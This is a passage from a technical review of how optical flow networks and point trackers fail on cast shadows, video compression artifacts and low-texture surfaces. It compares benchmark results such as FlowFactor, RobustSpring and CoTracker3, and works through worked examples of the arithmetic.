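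Two years before the cow example, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2022) encountered the same behaviour in *Learning Shadow Correspondence for Video Shadow Detection*, but they wanted flow that follows shadows. They were trying to detect shadows in video and check that the predicted outlines stayed steady over time. Their check moves the outline predicted for the next frame back along the flow and measures how far it overlaps the outline for the current frame. They report that flow computed from colour frames concentrates on objects and fails to capture shadows, and leave the details to their supplementary material.

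Ding and colleagues got around this problem by running the flow network, ARFlow, on the correct shadow masks instead of the colour frames. A mask is a black-and-white picture that shows only the shape of the shadow. Like the blank floor in the earlier example, it has no texture that could hold the flow in place, so the network can match only the moving outline.

The two reports agree, although "ambiguous" and "can't capture shadows" sound like different findings. In both, flow computed from colour frames follows physical surfaces rather than shadows. This is more surprising for ARFlow than for RAFT. RAFT is trained on labels, and in its usual versions most of them come from rendered scenes where shadows have no motion of their own. ARFlow is trained without labels. *Temporal Feature Warping for Video Shadow Detection* (Hu, Le and Samaras, 2021) used a version trained on the frames of Sintel,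 and Ding and colleagues may have used the same one. Networks of this kind are usually trained by shifting one frame along the predicted flow and penalising any remaining difference from the other frame. This rewards matching brightness patterns, whether a surface or a shadow causes them, so ARFlow ought to follow shadows more readily than RAFT.

Both networks may have ignored the shadows because the ground was textured. Smoothing could also explain it, since flow networks tend to give neighbouring pixels similar motion, and a small shadow surrounded by ground could take on the ground's motion. Neither texture nor smoothing would help when a large shadow moves across a bare wall. The evidence is also limited to one example, of a cow, and one general remark, with no error rate for either.

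Hu and colleagues got useful results from flow in shadow videos only after adapting it. They noted that Sintel differs from shadow footage in its objects and in how things hide one another, so they added a small four-layer network to correct ARFlow's output and trained it together with their shadow detector. The detector used the corrected flow to line up features from neighbouring frames. On ViSha, a set of 120 real videos with labelled shadows, the detector missed 11.9 per cent of shadow pixels, compared with 31.8 per cent for the previous video method. But it wrongly marked 12.2 per cent of non-shadow pixels as shadow, up from 1.8 per cent.

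This is consistent with the finding that flow misses shadows. The small correcting network learned from shadow labels, so it may have supplied the shadow motion that ARFlow missed. Many shadows also move in the image only because the camera moves, so they have the same flow as the ground they fall on.

### Current networks under changing light

The results of the largest recent test of optical flow under changing light are less reassuring than the cow example. *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* scored about 40 networks on a group of 250 pairs of still scenes in the FlowFactor dataset, counting false motion of 3 pixels or more as an outlier. It used the versions that the networks' developers had trained on FlyingChairs and then FlyingThings3D.

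The table shows the results for some of them, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the lighting scores. The last column gives the outlier rate on a separate group of pairs in which points really move by at least 25 pixels.

| Network | Outliers when only light changes (%) | 95% interval | Outliers on large motions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAFT | 1.0 | 0.1–2.3 | 29.7 |
| CRAFT | 4.0 | 2.3–5.9 | 20.1 |
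| RAFT | 6.9 | 4.6–9.6 | 28.2 |
| GMA | 7.4 | 4.7–10.2 | 31.1 |
| GMFlowNet | 7.4 | 5.0–10.0 | 10.1 |
| FlowFormer++ | 12.5 | 9.7–15.5 | 4.7 |
| FlowNetC | 21.5 | 17.7–25.4 | 60.9 |
| SEA-RAFT (small) | 22.2 | 18.2–26.2 | 42.5 |
| FlowNetS | 32.6 | 28.3–37.0 | 67.7 |

FlowNetC, the full-sized relative of the network in the 2018 experiment, has three times RAFT's outlier rate, but the small version of SEA-RAFT, a 2024 successor to RAFT, does no better than FlowNetC. These networks learned from the same two rendered datasets, so the data alone can't explain the differences between them. Training details varied between developers, and WAFT may have had an advantage. The version tested is labelled "dav2", which probably stands for Depth Anything V2, a depth network whose training included real photographs. If so, WAFT's 1.0 per cent doesn't show what a network can learn from renders alone.

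Ordinary benchmarks can hide these differences. On KITTI, the small SEA-RAFT looks slightly better than GMA, a network that builds on RAFT, with an outlier rate of 14.7 per cent against 16.5 per cent. But when only the light changes, SEA-RAFT's outlier rate is three times GMA's. *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* includes an example of a still scene with a drastic change of light, in which GMA's flow stays close to zero while SEA-RAFT's shows motion.

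The lighting pairs combine changes of intensity, glare and shadows, and the published scores don't separate them, so none of these figures is an error rate for shadows. *Real-World Evaluation of Optical Flow with Varying Lighting Conditions* (Ge, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the same university, also covers flow under changing light, and Ge's poster lists the same three conditions as separate difficulties. Dimming a lamp can darken the whole frame without creating any moving edge. Glare can saturate the sensor and erase the texture underneath. A shadow usually preserves the texture but adds an edge that moves. RAFT could therefore handle nearly every shadow correctly and still reach 6.9 per cent because of glare.

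So neither FlowFactor nor the 2018 experiment isolates cast shadows. FlowFactor's still scenes also leave out the most common case in street video, the shadow of a person walking. Because FlowFactor scores only flow networks, it doesn't show whether a point tracker would stay on a mark on the pavement as a shadow passes over it.

A direct test would use a fixed camera to film a shadow crossing the same still surface twice, once with texture on the surface and once without. It would score only the pixels the shadow passes over. Repeating the test with the person casting the shadow in and out of view would show whether networks attach a shadow's motion to the object that casts it.

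Such a test would also have to include real movement, because a still scene rewards any network that tends to predict small motions. A program that always predicted zero motion would score perfectly on FlowFactor's lighting pairs. *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* found that, among the networks that did best in at least one of FlowFactor's groups, those that ranked better on large motions tended to rank worse on lighting. FlowFormer++ has the lowest error on large motions, but its error under changing light is nearly twice RAFT's. This may be because a network that is good at finding distant matches will also find them for a patch of floor that has only changed in brightness. The trade-off isn't absolute, since GMFlowNet roughly equals RAFT under changing light and makes about a third as many errors on large motions.

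## Compression artifacts read as texture and motion

Unlike shadows, which are part of the filmed scene, compression artifacts appear only when software saves the video. Both can make a network detect motion on a still surface or an edge where no object ends. Which mistake an artifact is more likely to cause depends on how the codec, the program that compresses and restores the video, divides up and stores the picture.

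### How a codec stores a video

One second of uncompressed full-HD video takes up about 1.5 gigabits. A streaming service may send it in 5 megabits, so the codec has to shrink it to about 1/300 of its size. H.264 is old but still among the most widely used codecs in practice (Reich, Hahn and colleagues, 2024, *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs*). H.264 works in six steps.

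1. The encoder cuts each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which it can subdivide.
2. For most frames, it looks for a similar block in a frame it has already stored. It records where that block lies (the motion vector) and keeps only the difference between the two.
3. It rewrites the difference as a sum of wave patterns: a flat average, then slow waves, then finer ripples.
4. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds to a whole number, so weak patterns become zero. The quantisation parameter (QP), from 0 to 51, sets the step size, which doubles with every 6 points. At QP 35 the step is ten times as large as at QP 15.
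5. If nothing remains after rounding, the encoder can mark the block as skipped. The decoder then copies the block from an earlier frame.
6. At intervals, the encoder stores a full frame, or keyframe, without reference to earlier ones, so that playback can start there.

JPEG, the still-image format, uses 8 by 8 blocks, wave patterns and rounding, but no prediction, skipping or keyframes.

### What the viewer and the network get

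Rounding can make a smooth surface appear to have edges. Suppose a wall brightens by 2 levels per pixel, from 100 to 130 across two neighbouring blocks of 8 pixels. If rounding leaves only each block's average, the first block becomes 107 throughout and the second 123. This creates an edge of 16 levels between the eighth and ninth pixels. A depth network could mistake the edge for the rim of a surface, and a segmentation network could mistake it for an outline.

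This edge stays in place when the camera moves. If a pan shifts the wall 3 pixels to the right, every pixel gets 6 levels darker and the blocks become 101 and 117, but the edge stays between the eighth and ninth pixels. On the original wall, the flow equation gives the right answer, 6 ÷ 2 = 3 pixels. At the block edge it gives 6 ÷ 16, or about 0.4 pixels, so it misses most of the motion. But a program that searches for moving objects may mark the patch as an object moving with the camera, because everything around it slides past. H.264 smooths its block edges after decoding, so they are usually fainter than JPEG's.

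Ringing is the ripples that appear on either side of a sharp edge. Representing the edge takes both slow and fine waves, and the ripples remain when rounding removes the fine ones. In the invented example below, a bright object moves one pixel to the left in front of a plain background, within one block of 8 pixels. The codec keeps the four slowest of the eight wave patterns.

| | Original row | Row after coding |
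|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 150, 150 | 48, 53, 53, 45, 45, 72, 122, 163 |
| Frame 2 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 150, 150, 150 | 58, 45, 37, 50, 82, 120, 147, 160 |

The third pixel drops from 53 to 37, although both frames show only plain background there. So the background next to the object gains a faint texture that changes whenever the object moves. A flow network may extend the object's motion into this margin, and a mask may be wider than the object.

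Skipped blocks produce frozen patches. Suppose a slow pan moves a faintly patterned wall by half a pixel per frame. The difference between neighbouring frames may be so small that it rounds to zero, and the encoder skips the block. If it skips three frames and updates the block in the fourth, the decoded wall moves by 0, 0, 0 and then 2 pixels. A network that follows the decoded pixels will estimate no motion for three frames and then four times the true motion in the fourth.

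Motion vectors can also add real movement to the decoded picture. The encoder picks whichever earlier block takes the fewest bits to reuse, whether or not it shows the same piece of surface. On a nearly blank wall, many positions match about equally well, so the encoder may copy faint grain from a few pixels away. The grain then slides across the still wall. This is the clearest case of hallucinated motion from coding, because the decoded pixels move at one speed and in one direction, as they do at a shadow's edge.

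Copying errors build up from frame to frame until a keyframe clears them all at once. Frozen patches jump to their current position, copied grain disappears and many blocks change slightly in brightness. Together, these changes look like the whole picture moving briefly. The effect is often strongest in blank areas, where a small change in brightness corresponds to a large displacement. This false motion recurs at every keyframe, regardless of what happens in the scene.

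### RobustSpring's JPEG test

RobustSpring includes a large-scale test of still-image compression. Oei and colleagues started from the test frames of Spring, a high-resolution dataset rendered from an animated film. These frames show 1,000 moments, each seen by two side-by-side cameras. They made 20 damaged copies of the whole test set, using colour changes, several kinds of blur and noise, weather, and quality losses such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Where it made sense, they kept the damage consistent over time and between the two cameras. Snowflakes, for instance, follow paths through the 3D scene.

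Oei and colleagues applied each kind of damage at a single strength. They adjusted most kinds until SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, fell to about 0.7, but for noise they went down to about 0.2. JPEG compression reached 0.7 at quality 6 out of 100, far harsher than in an ordinary photograph. To check whether such strengths looked reasonable, they showed 14 people five kinds of damage, including pixelation and fog but not JPEG. In 87 per cent of comparisons, the viewers picked the chosen strength over a weaker and a stronger one.

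The main score is the stability measure R described earlier, which is how far the damage shifts a network's predictions. The table gives R for JPEG, the share of pixels whose flow JPEG shifts by more than one pixel, and the network's error on clean frames.

| Network | Average shift under JPEG (pixels) | Pixels shifting by more than 1 pixel (%) | Error on clean frames (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
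| SEA-RAFT | 4.02 | 34.86 | 0.36 |
| GMFlow | 3.32 | 83.54 | 0.94 |
| RAFT | 3.19 | 37.72 | 1.48 |
| SPyNet | 2.95 | 53.97 | 4.16 |
| FlowFormer | 2.89 | 42.62 | 0.72 |
| PWC-Net | 2.88 | 49.15 | 2.29 |
| FlowNet2 | 2.56 | 31.00 | 1.04 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 2.09 | 41.69 | 0.64 |
| GMA | 1.92 | 38.70 | 0.91 |

SEA-RAFT has the largest average shift of the nine, yet only FlowNet2 has a smaller share of pixels that shift by more than a pixel. The 65 per cent of SEA-RAFT's pixels that shift by a pixel or less add at most 0.65 pixels to its average. The remaining 35 per cent must account for the other 3.37, so they shift by at least 9.7 pixels on average. For GMA, the same calculation gives between 3.4 and 5 pixels. JPEG therefore leaves about two thirds of SEA-RAFT's flow nearly intact and shifts the rest by a large amount. The damage to GMFlow is spread more evenly, with 84 per cent of its pixels shifting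 by more than a pixel, but by just under 4 pixels on average.

Most of the shift in SEA-RAFT's predictions must be error, because JPEG compression doesn't change the true flow. Its clean predictions are 0.36 pixels from the true flow, so a shift of 4.02 pixels leaves them at least 3.66 pixels away, about ten times the clean error. The same calculation gives a minimum error of only 1.71 pixels for RAFT, and no minimum above zero for SPyNet, because SPyNet's clean error is larger than its shift.

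The loss of fine detail is probably not the main cause. Gaussian blur and pixelation also remove fine detail, but when Oei and colleagues tuned them to the same similarity score as JPEG, these corruptions shifted SEA-RAFT's flow by only 0.23 and 0.41 pixels. Two differences between JPEG and blur could matter. JPEG adds block edges and ripples on the same grid in both frames, and its rounding erases faint patterns of almost any size, whereas blur keeps the broad ones. RobustSpring doesn't separate these two effects, and its scores don't show where in the image the large shifts occur.

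RobustSpring also tests six stereo models, four of which learned disparity only from rendered scenes, in FlyingThings3D and the two smaller datasets released with it. JPEG compression shifted these four models' disparity estimates by more than a pixel at 55 to 61 per cent of pixels, depending on the model. For two of these networks, versions tuned on real KITTI images had higher shares, at 66 and 68 per cent. The KITTI versions specialise in street scenes and were already less accurate on Spring's clean frames, so the higher shares don't show that training on real images makes models more sensitive to compression.

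### How far the JPEG result carries

RobustSpring's JPEG test covers only some of the artifacts found in compressed video. JPEG compresses each frame separately, so the test includes block edges and ringing but no frozen patches, sliding grain or keyframe jumps. The source frames are also rendered, so they lack the sensor noise that a codec has to store or discard in real footage.

Its nine flow networks are also a poor sample of models trained only on synthetic data. The appendix lists seven of them as "Sintel", a training stage into which developers often mix real driving footage, and Oei and colleagues mention that FlowFormer was trained on KITTI. MS-RAFT+ was also trained on KITTI and HD1K, another real driving dataset. SEA-RAFT's entry is "Spring (M)", which suggests training on Spring, although Oei and colleagues write in the main text that no model was fine-tuned on Spring. If the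 appendix is right, SEA-RAFT's very low error on clean frames partly reflects training on the same film, and the contrast with its JPEG result is less surprising.

Oei and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts behaviour on real images by picking the noisiest tenth of KITTI's frames, 20 in all. They compared each network's accuracy on these frames with its accuracy on the rest, and divided the result by its normal error. Networks that coped well with artificial noise on Spring also coped well with the noisy KITTI frames, except FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected. The check is encouraging for noise but doesn't cover compression. It may not isolate noise either, because ten of the 20 frames have consecutive numbers and so may come from a single drive with its own scenery and motion.

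### Compressing real footage

Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on real images in *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* and, unlike Oei and colleagues, also compared the predictions on the compressed images with reference flow. They compressed 80 pairs of KITTI frames at five JPEG quality levels, from 25 down to 7. RAFT's average error rose from 4.3 to 10.3 pixels. Its predictions shifted by an average of 7.6 pixels, so most of the shift was a loss of accuracy.

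Fog changed the pixel values far more than JPEG did, but raised RAFT's error only to 6.3 pixels. Yi and colleagues attribute this to small local patterns, which a flow network needs to match one frame to the next. Fog fades the picture but keeps these patterns, while JPEG destroys them. JPEG also did more harm than exaggerated colours when the two had similar image-quality scores, so the severity of the settings doesn't fully explain the difference.

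At similar SSIM, JPEG compression, lens spatter and glass-like blur shifted RAFT's and GMA's predictions 2 to 6.4 times as far on KITTI as on RobustSpring. Rendered tests may therefore understate the problem. Yi and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because the motions, the trained versions of the networks and the code that damaged the images also differed.

The networks in this KITTI test had been trained on rendered datasets and HD1K. Yi and colleagues then fine-tuned all 14 supervised versions on 120 other KITTI pairs, using only undamaged images. The error that JPEG added fell in every version, from 6.0 to 3.8 pixels for RAFT and from 4.7 to 1.2 for DPFlow, a 2025 network. None had been trained on JPEG images, so the gain must have come from something else in the KITTI footage. Perhaps a network that has learned how a road usually moves needs less of the road's texture. RAFT's error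 on clean images fell by a larger proportion, from 4.3 to 1.8 pixels, so it became more sensitive to JPEG relative to its clean performance.

Yi and colleagues tested H.264 compression on handheld GoPro video with nine flow networks. They used five settings of the constant rate factor, which targets a fixed quality, and five average bitrates. At 30 frames a second, the fixed-quality settings shifted the predictions by 2.3 to 2.8 pixels on average, depending on the network. The bitrate settings shifted them by 1.4 to 1.8 pixels, and JPEG by 0.8 to 1.6. The choice of network made little difference at this frame rate, unlike in the tests with changing light. At 10 frames a second, where objects move further between frames, the fixed-quality settings shifted the predictions by 3.9 to 5.8 pixels.

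The H.264 and JPEG settings aren't matched, so these numbers don't show that H.264 is worse. GoPro footage also has no reference flow, so the scores measure only stability. The encoding was unusual too, because Yi and colleagues used a neural network to insert frames until the video ran at 960 frames a second before compressing it. This made neighbouring frames almost identical, which favours skipped blocks, and put 32 coding steps between the two frames that a flow network compared.

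Reich and colleagues used a simpler setup, with a RAFT model trained only on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D. They took eight-frame clips from Cityscapes, a dataset of German street driving footage, and encoded them with H.264 at QP values from 0 to 51, with one keyframe per clip. They then compared the model's predictions on these clips with its predictions on the uncompressed versions. The predictions hardly changed up to QP 15. Above that, the difference grew roughly linearly, and it exceeded 25 pixels at QP 51.

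In the example shown, a QP of 20 makes no real difference. At QP 35 the flow deteriorates noticeably, especially in areas with little texture such as the road, but stays accurate on a car and a cyclist. At QP 50 the flow on the car and cyclist fails too. The camera is on a moving car, so the road does move in the image, and the errors there are inaccurate estimates of that motion rather than hallucinated motion. QP 35 is not extreme. *MVFlow* (2023), which describes a flow network for compressed video, gives QP 37 as the most common value in practice.

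This kind of failure doesn't require rendered training data. Reich and colleagues also tested DeepLabV3, a network trained on real street scenes from Cityscapes to label each pixel with the kind of thing it shows. At a JPEG quality of 60, it mislabelled parts of a pavement and a pole as fence. At quality 20, it mislabelled large areas, including the road, although the picture still looked much like the original.

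### Adding the camera's defects to training images

If a network fails on blurred or compressed images because its training data contained none, adding the same defects to its training images should help. Mayer and colleagues tested this in 2018 with two camera defects. They expected the defects to make learning harder, because the pixels would match the exact labels less closely, but also to let the network learn to ignore the defects, because the labels would stay the same.

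Mayer and colleagues first imitated the commercial stereo camera mentioned earlier, a Bumblebee2, by using an image editor to add its lens blur and overly strong colours to all of FlyingThings3D. They then trained one disparity network from scratch on the altered set and another on the original. On real pictures from the camera, the network trained on altered images produced much finer detail, especially near the borders, where the lens blur is worst. It also made more sensible guesses for areas that only one of the two lenses could see. These pictures had no reference depth, so the results were judged by eye.

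The second experiment tested the effect of the coloured fringes left by colour interpolation. Mayer and colleagues simulated what a Bayer-pattern sensor would record from each rendered image, then rebuilt the full colours with a simple method that leaves such fringes. Fine-tuning a disparity network on these images improved its KITTI 2015 score by 5 per cent compared with fine-tuning on clean ones. The true gain may be larger, because the fringes mostly affect object outlines, where KITTI's reference data has gaps. Fine-tuning on KITTI's own labels worked better, because the network also learned what streets look like.

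Both experiments copied the flaws of one camera, and neither included compression. They used stereo networks because errors are easier to see in a disparity map, though Mayer and colleagues presume that the results also apply to flow networks.

Heavy augmentation, or altering the training images, may also help models tolerate compression. In the Cityscapes test, Reich and colleagues included SMURF, which has the same design as RAFT but learns without labels. Between QP 15 and 40, its predictions shifted less than RAFT's, which they attribute to SMURF's heavier augmentation. SMURF also did well in the KITTI test, where JPEG added only 1.1 pixels to its error. But that version was trained on real KITTI frames, so the result could be due to the real footage, the augmentation, or both. Neither test varied the augmentation alone.

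A direct test would train two otherwise identical networks, one on compressed images and one on clean images. Yi and colleagues published damaged copies of their 120 KITTI training pairs, including JPEG-compressed ones, that could be used for part of this test, but they trained only on the clean pairs. Oei and colleagues published no damaged training images because RobustSpring is meant to test networks on types of damage absent from their training.

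Rendered clips suit such a trial well because a developer can run them through a real H.264 encoder and keep the original labels. The encoder needs the whole clip, since frozen patches and keyframe jumps depend on earlier frames. The encoded clips would then contain block edges, ripples and sliding grain that the labels don't mark as objects or motion, and the network could learn to ignore them.

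Frozen patches are more difficult because the label can contain motion that the decoded pixels don't show. If a wall moves half a pixel per frame while its decoded pixels stay the same, the network can predict the motion correctly only by inferring it from the surroundings. Inferring motion this way would help during a pan, but it could cause new errors where a blank surface is still and something next to it moves.

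## Low-texture regions, where the model fills in

Lossy compression can erase the faint pattern on a wall, and some walls have almost no pattern to begin with. A flow network still has to give every pixel of such a wall a displacement. Because there is little to match between the frames, it relies on the surroundings and on what it learned in training.

### The aperture problem

Suppose a large sheet of white paper slides 3 pixels to the right and 5 pixels down across a dark desk. A small window shows only part of the sheet's left edge, which is straight and slightly blurred. The movement to the right is visible through the window, but the movement down leaves no trace, because every part of a straight edge looks like the part above it. This is the aperture problem again, now for a whole edge instead of a single pixel. If brightness rises by 20 levels per pixel across the edge, every pixel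 on it gives the same flow equation:

20u + 0v − 60 = 0

So u is 3, and v can be anything. More pixels from the same edge only repeat the equation. If the window is large enough to include the sheet's top corner, pixels on the top edge add a second equation, 0u + 20v − 100 = 0, which gives v = 5.

A blank wall is harder because both gradients are zero and the brightness doesn't change, so the equation becomes 0u + 0v + 0 = 0, which every displacement satisfies. A larger window helps only if it includes something textured that moves with the wall, such as a light switch rather than a passer-by.

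A cloudless sky gives little evidence of motion when the camera pans, since most of its pixels hardly change. Water often has a visible pattern, but it can mislead, since ripples behind a stone in a stream can stay in place while the water flows through them. Repeated patterns can make motion ambiguous. If identical tiles repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 2 pixels looks the same as a shift of 12 wherever the edge of the tiling is out of view.

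### How a network fills in the blanks

Horn and Schunck's method pulls each motion estimate towards the average of its neighbours, and where the image gradient is zero, the estimate becomes that average. In a row of five pixels, suppose the first is on a light switch, with a motion of 0, and the last is on a passer-by's sleeve, with a motion of 4 pixels. The three pixels of blank wall between them get motions of 1, 2 and 3 pixels, because each value is the average of the two beside it. The wall is still, so all three estimates are wrong, and the last is large enough to count as an outlier under KITTI's rule.

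Neural networks usually have no such rule built in, but training on rendered labels rewards similar behaviour. A renderer labels blank pixels as exactly as textured ones. In FlyingChairs, a plain seat moves with the outline of its chair, so a network can lower its error by extending the outline's motion inwards. When a person walks past a bare wall, the person's outline also borders the wall, and a network that extends the outline's motion into the wall predicts motion where there is none.

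Point trackers can also infer a point's motion from other points. *CoTracker3* (Karaev, 2025) compares a tracker with and without sharing information between tracks. On Dynamic Replica, a set of rendered videos, sharing raised position accuracy from 35.9 to 41.0 for hidden points and from 71.3 to 72.9 for visible ones. Karaev's explanation is that the tracker can use visible points to guess where a hidden one is. A visible point on a blank surface gives the tracker almost as little information as a hidden point, so the tracker may well guess its position in the same way.

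Where the surroundings don't settle the matter, the best guess depends on what was common in the training data. Suppose that, among training patches that look like a certain blank wall, 60 per cent are still and 40 per cent move 10 pixels to the right. If the network predicts a motion of x pixels, its average error on these patches is

0.6x + 0.4(10 − x) = 4 + 0.2x

The error is smallest at x = 0, so the network learns to predict no motion. If the proportions are reversed, the error is smallest at x = 10, and the network learns to predict 10 pixels of motion for the same images. In both cases the lowest possible average error is 4 pixels, but the network outputs only a single number, which doesn't show this uncertainty.

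In a 2018 study, Mayer and colleagues found that how far things move in the training data affects a network's accuracy. A network trained on the original FlyingChairs, whose motions resemble Sintel's, had an error of 4.60 pixels on Sintel. The error rose to 4.99 when everything in the training data moved twice as far, and to 5.75 when it moved three times as far.

The layout of training scenes matters too. Driving, one of the smaller rendered sets released with FlyingThings3D, imitates KITTI's street scenes. Mayer and colleagues expected it to teach a network useful assumptions, such as a flat road at the bottom of the picture. Training on Driving gave an error of 11.09 pixels on KITTI, compared with 16.23 for FlyingChairs, but it nearly doubled the error on Sintel, from 5.73 to 10.95. These scores average over textured and blank pixels, so they don't show how much of the difference arose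 in blank areas. Driving also matches KITTI in lighting, materials and camera geometry, so layout may not explain the whole difference.

### The 2018 texture experiment

Mayer and colleagues trained a flow network separately on three sets of images that differed only in texture: flat-coloured cells, cloud-like noise and photographs. The cells have clear boundaries and range in width from a few pixels to a quarter of the image. The clouds have structure at every scale but almost no flat areas or sharp outlines. Mayer and colleagues tested each network on all three kinds of image and on Sintel's clean pass. The figures are average end-point errors in pixels.

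| Test images | Trained on cells | Trained on clouds | Trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sintel | 5.85 | 5.08 | 4.57 |
| Cells | 3.57 | 3.74 | 3.88 |
| Clouds | 6.10 | 3.70 | 4.13 |
| Photographs | 5.41 | 5.05 | 4.07 |

On each of the three textures, the network trained on that texture had the lowest error, but a mismatch raised the error by varying amounts. The network trained on photographs was only 0.31 pixels worse on cells than the network trained on cells, while the network trained on cells was 1.34 pixels worse on photographs than the network trained on photographs. Mayer and colleagues concluded that training textures need to be diverse. They used this to explain the poor results from Monkaa, a rendered dataset based on an animated film. Monkaa has complex objects and movements but repetitive textures.

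The result suggests that a network learns which kinds of pattern to use as evidence of motion. Cells have sharp borders that are easy to match, so a network trained on them has little need for the soft, faint detail found in clouds or on a plastered wall. In those areas, it would have to fill in motion that a better-trained network could still measure.

Flat areas in the training images weren't enough to prevent this. The cells had plenty of them, yet training on cells gave the largest error on Sintel. One possible reason is that the inside of a cell nearly always moves with the cell's border, but in a film, the strong edge nearest to a patch of blank sky may belong to a character walking in front of it. Mayer and colleagues didn't test this explanation or score flat areas separately.

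The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. It used the same slimmed-down FlowNetC as the lighting experiment, and its best network had an error of 4.57 pixels on Sintel's clean pass, compared with 1.89 for a RAFT model trained on Kubric. The differences between textures may be smaller for current networks, many of which start from encoders already trained on real photographs.

### What point trackers do on featureless surfaces

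Reports of trackers failing on blank surfaces go back several years. *Self-Calibrating 4D Novel View Synthesis from Monocular Videos Using Gaussian Splatting* (2024) shows CoTracker, the predecessor of CoTracker3, misplacing points on a wall after 400 frames, and attributes this to the similarity of the wall's features. Aydemir and colleagues wrote in the introduction to a 2026 paper that some trackers handle fast motion but "drift under low texture", though they didn't measure the drift.

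*Track-On2* (2025) describes the failure in more detail for the tracker of the same name. The tracker divides each frame into patches and picks the one that looks most like the chosen point. It doesn't carry the point's coordinates from frame to frame, which helps it recover after a mistake. On a uniform surface, however, many patches match equally well, so the predictions jitter or drift. The paper shows this with a regular grid of points on a clip from RoboTAP, a set of 265 real videos of robots handling objects. Points on distinctive textures stay in place, while the grid gradually loses its shape in textureless areas.

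Karaev compared trackers by eye using a grid of 100 by 100 points, which covers blank areas that benchmarks largely skip. When the motion is simple, the points should keep their grid pattern. LocoTrack and BootsTAPIR lost more background points than CoTracker3 did.

Some trackers mark visible points as hidden when the surface has little texture. *Densemarks* (2025), which uses point tracks to learn how to match points between pictures of heads, includes a manual check of tracks in 100 videos. About 9 per cent of the tracks were wrongly marked as hidden, and about 3 per cent drifted noticeably. Most of the wrongly hidden tracks began on less textured surfaces such as hair, clothes and headwear. The videos had high resolution and smooth head movements, which make tracking easier, so error rates could be higher on other footage. Marking a visible point as hidden does less harm than false motion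 if the next program ignores hidden points.

Fine-tuning on real video may do little for blank surfaces if few of the training points lie on them. Aydemir and colleagues took two thirds of their training points from SIFT detections, which favour distinctive patches, and the rest from areas that change between frames. A still, blank wall will rarely contain either kind of point. Karaev compared four ways of choosing points. On RGB-Stacking, a set of rendered robot videos with many textureless areas, spreading the points evenly gave the highest position accuracy, but its lead over SIFT was small (84.0 against 83.3), and SIFT did slightly better on the other sets.

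### Whether rendered training is to blame

If rendered training causes these failures, adding real video to the training should help most on real footage of featureless objects. *Track-On* (2025), which introduced the tracker that Track-On2 builds on, reports that RoboTAP contains such objects and that fine-tuning on real videos improves results there substantially. RGB-Stacking provides rendered footage for comparison. The table gives Average Jaccard scores published by Karaev. "Online" trackers process a video in short windows, and "offline" trackers see all of it at once.

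| Tracker | Real training videos | RGB-Stacking (rendered) | RoboTAP (real) | DAVIS (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTracker3, online | none | 71.1 | 60.8 | 64.5 |
| CoTracker3, online | 15,000 | 71.7 | 66.4 | 63.8 |
| CoTracker3, offline | none | 74.0 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| CoTracker3, offline | 15,000 | 74.3 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| TAPIR | none | 55.5 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| BootsTAPIR | 15 million | 70.8 | 64.9 | 61.4 |

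CoTracker3's results are consistent with a sim-to-real failure. Training on real videos raised its scores by about 5 points on RoboTAP and by less than 1 on RGB-Stacking. Before that training, it scored higher on RGB-Stacking than on DAVIS, so textureless areas don't always lead to low scores.

BootsTAPIR, which extends TAPIR, doesn't fit this pattern. It scored about 5 points more than TAPIR on RoboTAP but 15 points more on RGB-Stacking. This suggests that real video can improve tracking on textureless surfaces, including rendered ones. But BootsTAPIR is two and a half times as large as TAPIR, so some of the gain may come from its size. The scores also cover all annotated points, not only those on textureless surfaces, and RoboTAP and RGB-Stacking differ in much more than whether their images are real or rendered.

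Another way to test the claim is to look at models trained mainly on real videos. In *Point Prompting*, Shrivastava, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tracked points with video generators of this kind, which had no training in tracking. They painted a red dot on the chosen point in the first frame, added noise to the rest of the video and had the generator restore it. The generator usually redrew the dot on the same part of the object in each frame, and a simple program then located the red pixels.

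This method also fails on blank surfaces. In one rendered Kubric clip, the generator didn't carry the dot forward, and Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to the surface's very low texture. So a model can lose a point on a blank surface even if it never learned to track from rendered labels.

The example is weak evidence beyond that, because the clip was unfamiliar to the generator in other ways. Shrivastava and colleagues' method had an Average Jaccard of 42.2 on DAVIS and 31.5 on Kubric, while CoTracker3 had 64.5 on DAVIS and 77.0 on Kubric. They attribute their low Kubric score to the clips being synthetic, with simple scenes, basic textures and erratic motion. Any of these could have contributed to the lost dot.

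*Tracking Any Point with Agentic Visual Reasoning* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal. Chen and colleagues showed general-purpose vision-language models two frames and asked them to find a point from the first frame in the second. GPT-6 Astra beat the tracker AllTracker on several kinds of real video, but AllTracker was clearly better on rendered clips. Chen and colleagues suggest differences in training data as a possible reason. They didn't break the scores down by texture, and GPT-6 Astra's weaker results on rendered clips may have nothing to do with blank surfaces.

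Low texture also causes trouble for older systems that match hand-designed features and are not trained on rendered data. *A Fast and Light-weight Non-Iterative Visual Odometry with RGB-D Cameras* (2025) reports office and laboratory tests of two such systems, ORB-SLAM2 and RTAB-MAP, which work out a camera's path from its images. ORB-SLAM2 lost tracking in four recordings and RTAB-MAP in two. The rooms had little texture, but the camera also shook considerably, so texture may not have been the only cause.

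### What no method can recover

A renderer can produce two clips with identical pixels and different labels. For example, a perfectly blank wall that fills the view looks the same whether it stays still or slides 10 pixels to the right. No method can label both clips correctly from the images alone, however realistic its training data. Any method that gives the same answer for both will be off by at least 5 pixels on average.

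Most real scenes contain more evidence than this. A wall has corners, a floor meets a skirting board, and a motion sensor may show that the camera is still. Filling in from such evidence is often correct, provided that the blank area moves with whatever supplies it. Chen and colleagues' system can do this in explicit steps. The model picks several landmarks around the point and finds them again in the second frame. A tool then fits a simple geometric transformation to these pairs and applies it to the point. The tool also reports the fitting error, which can reveal that the landmarks didn't all move together, though a good fit doesn't prove that the point moved with them.

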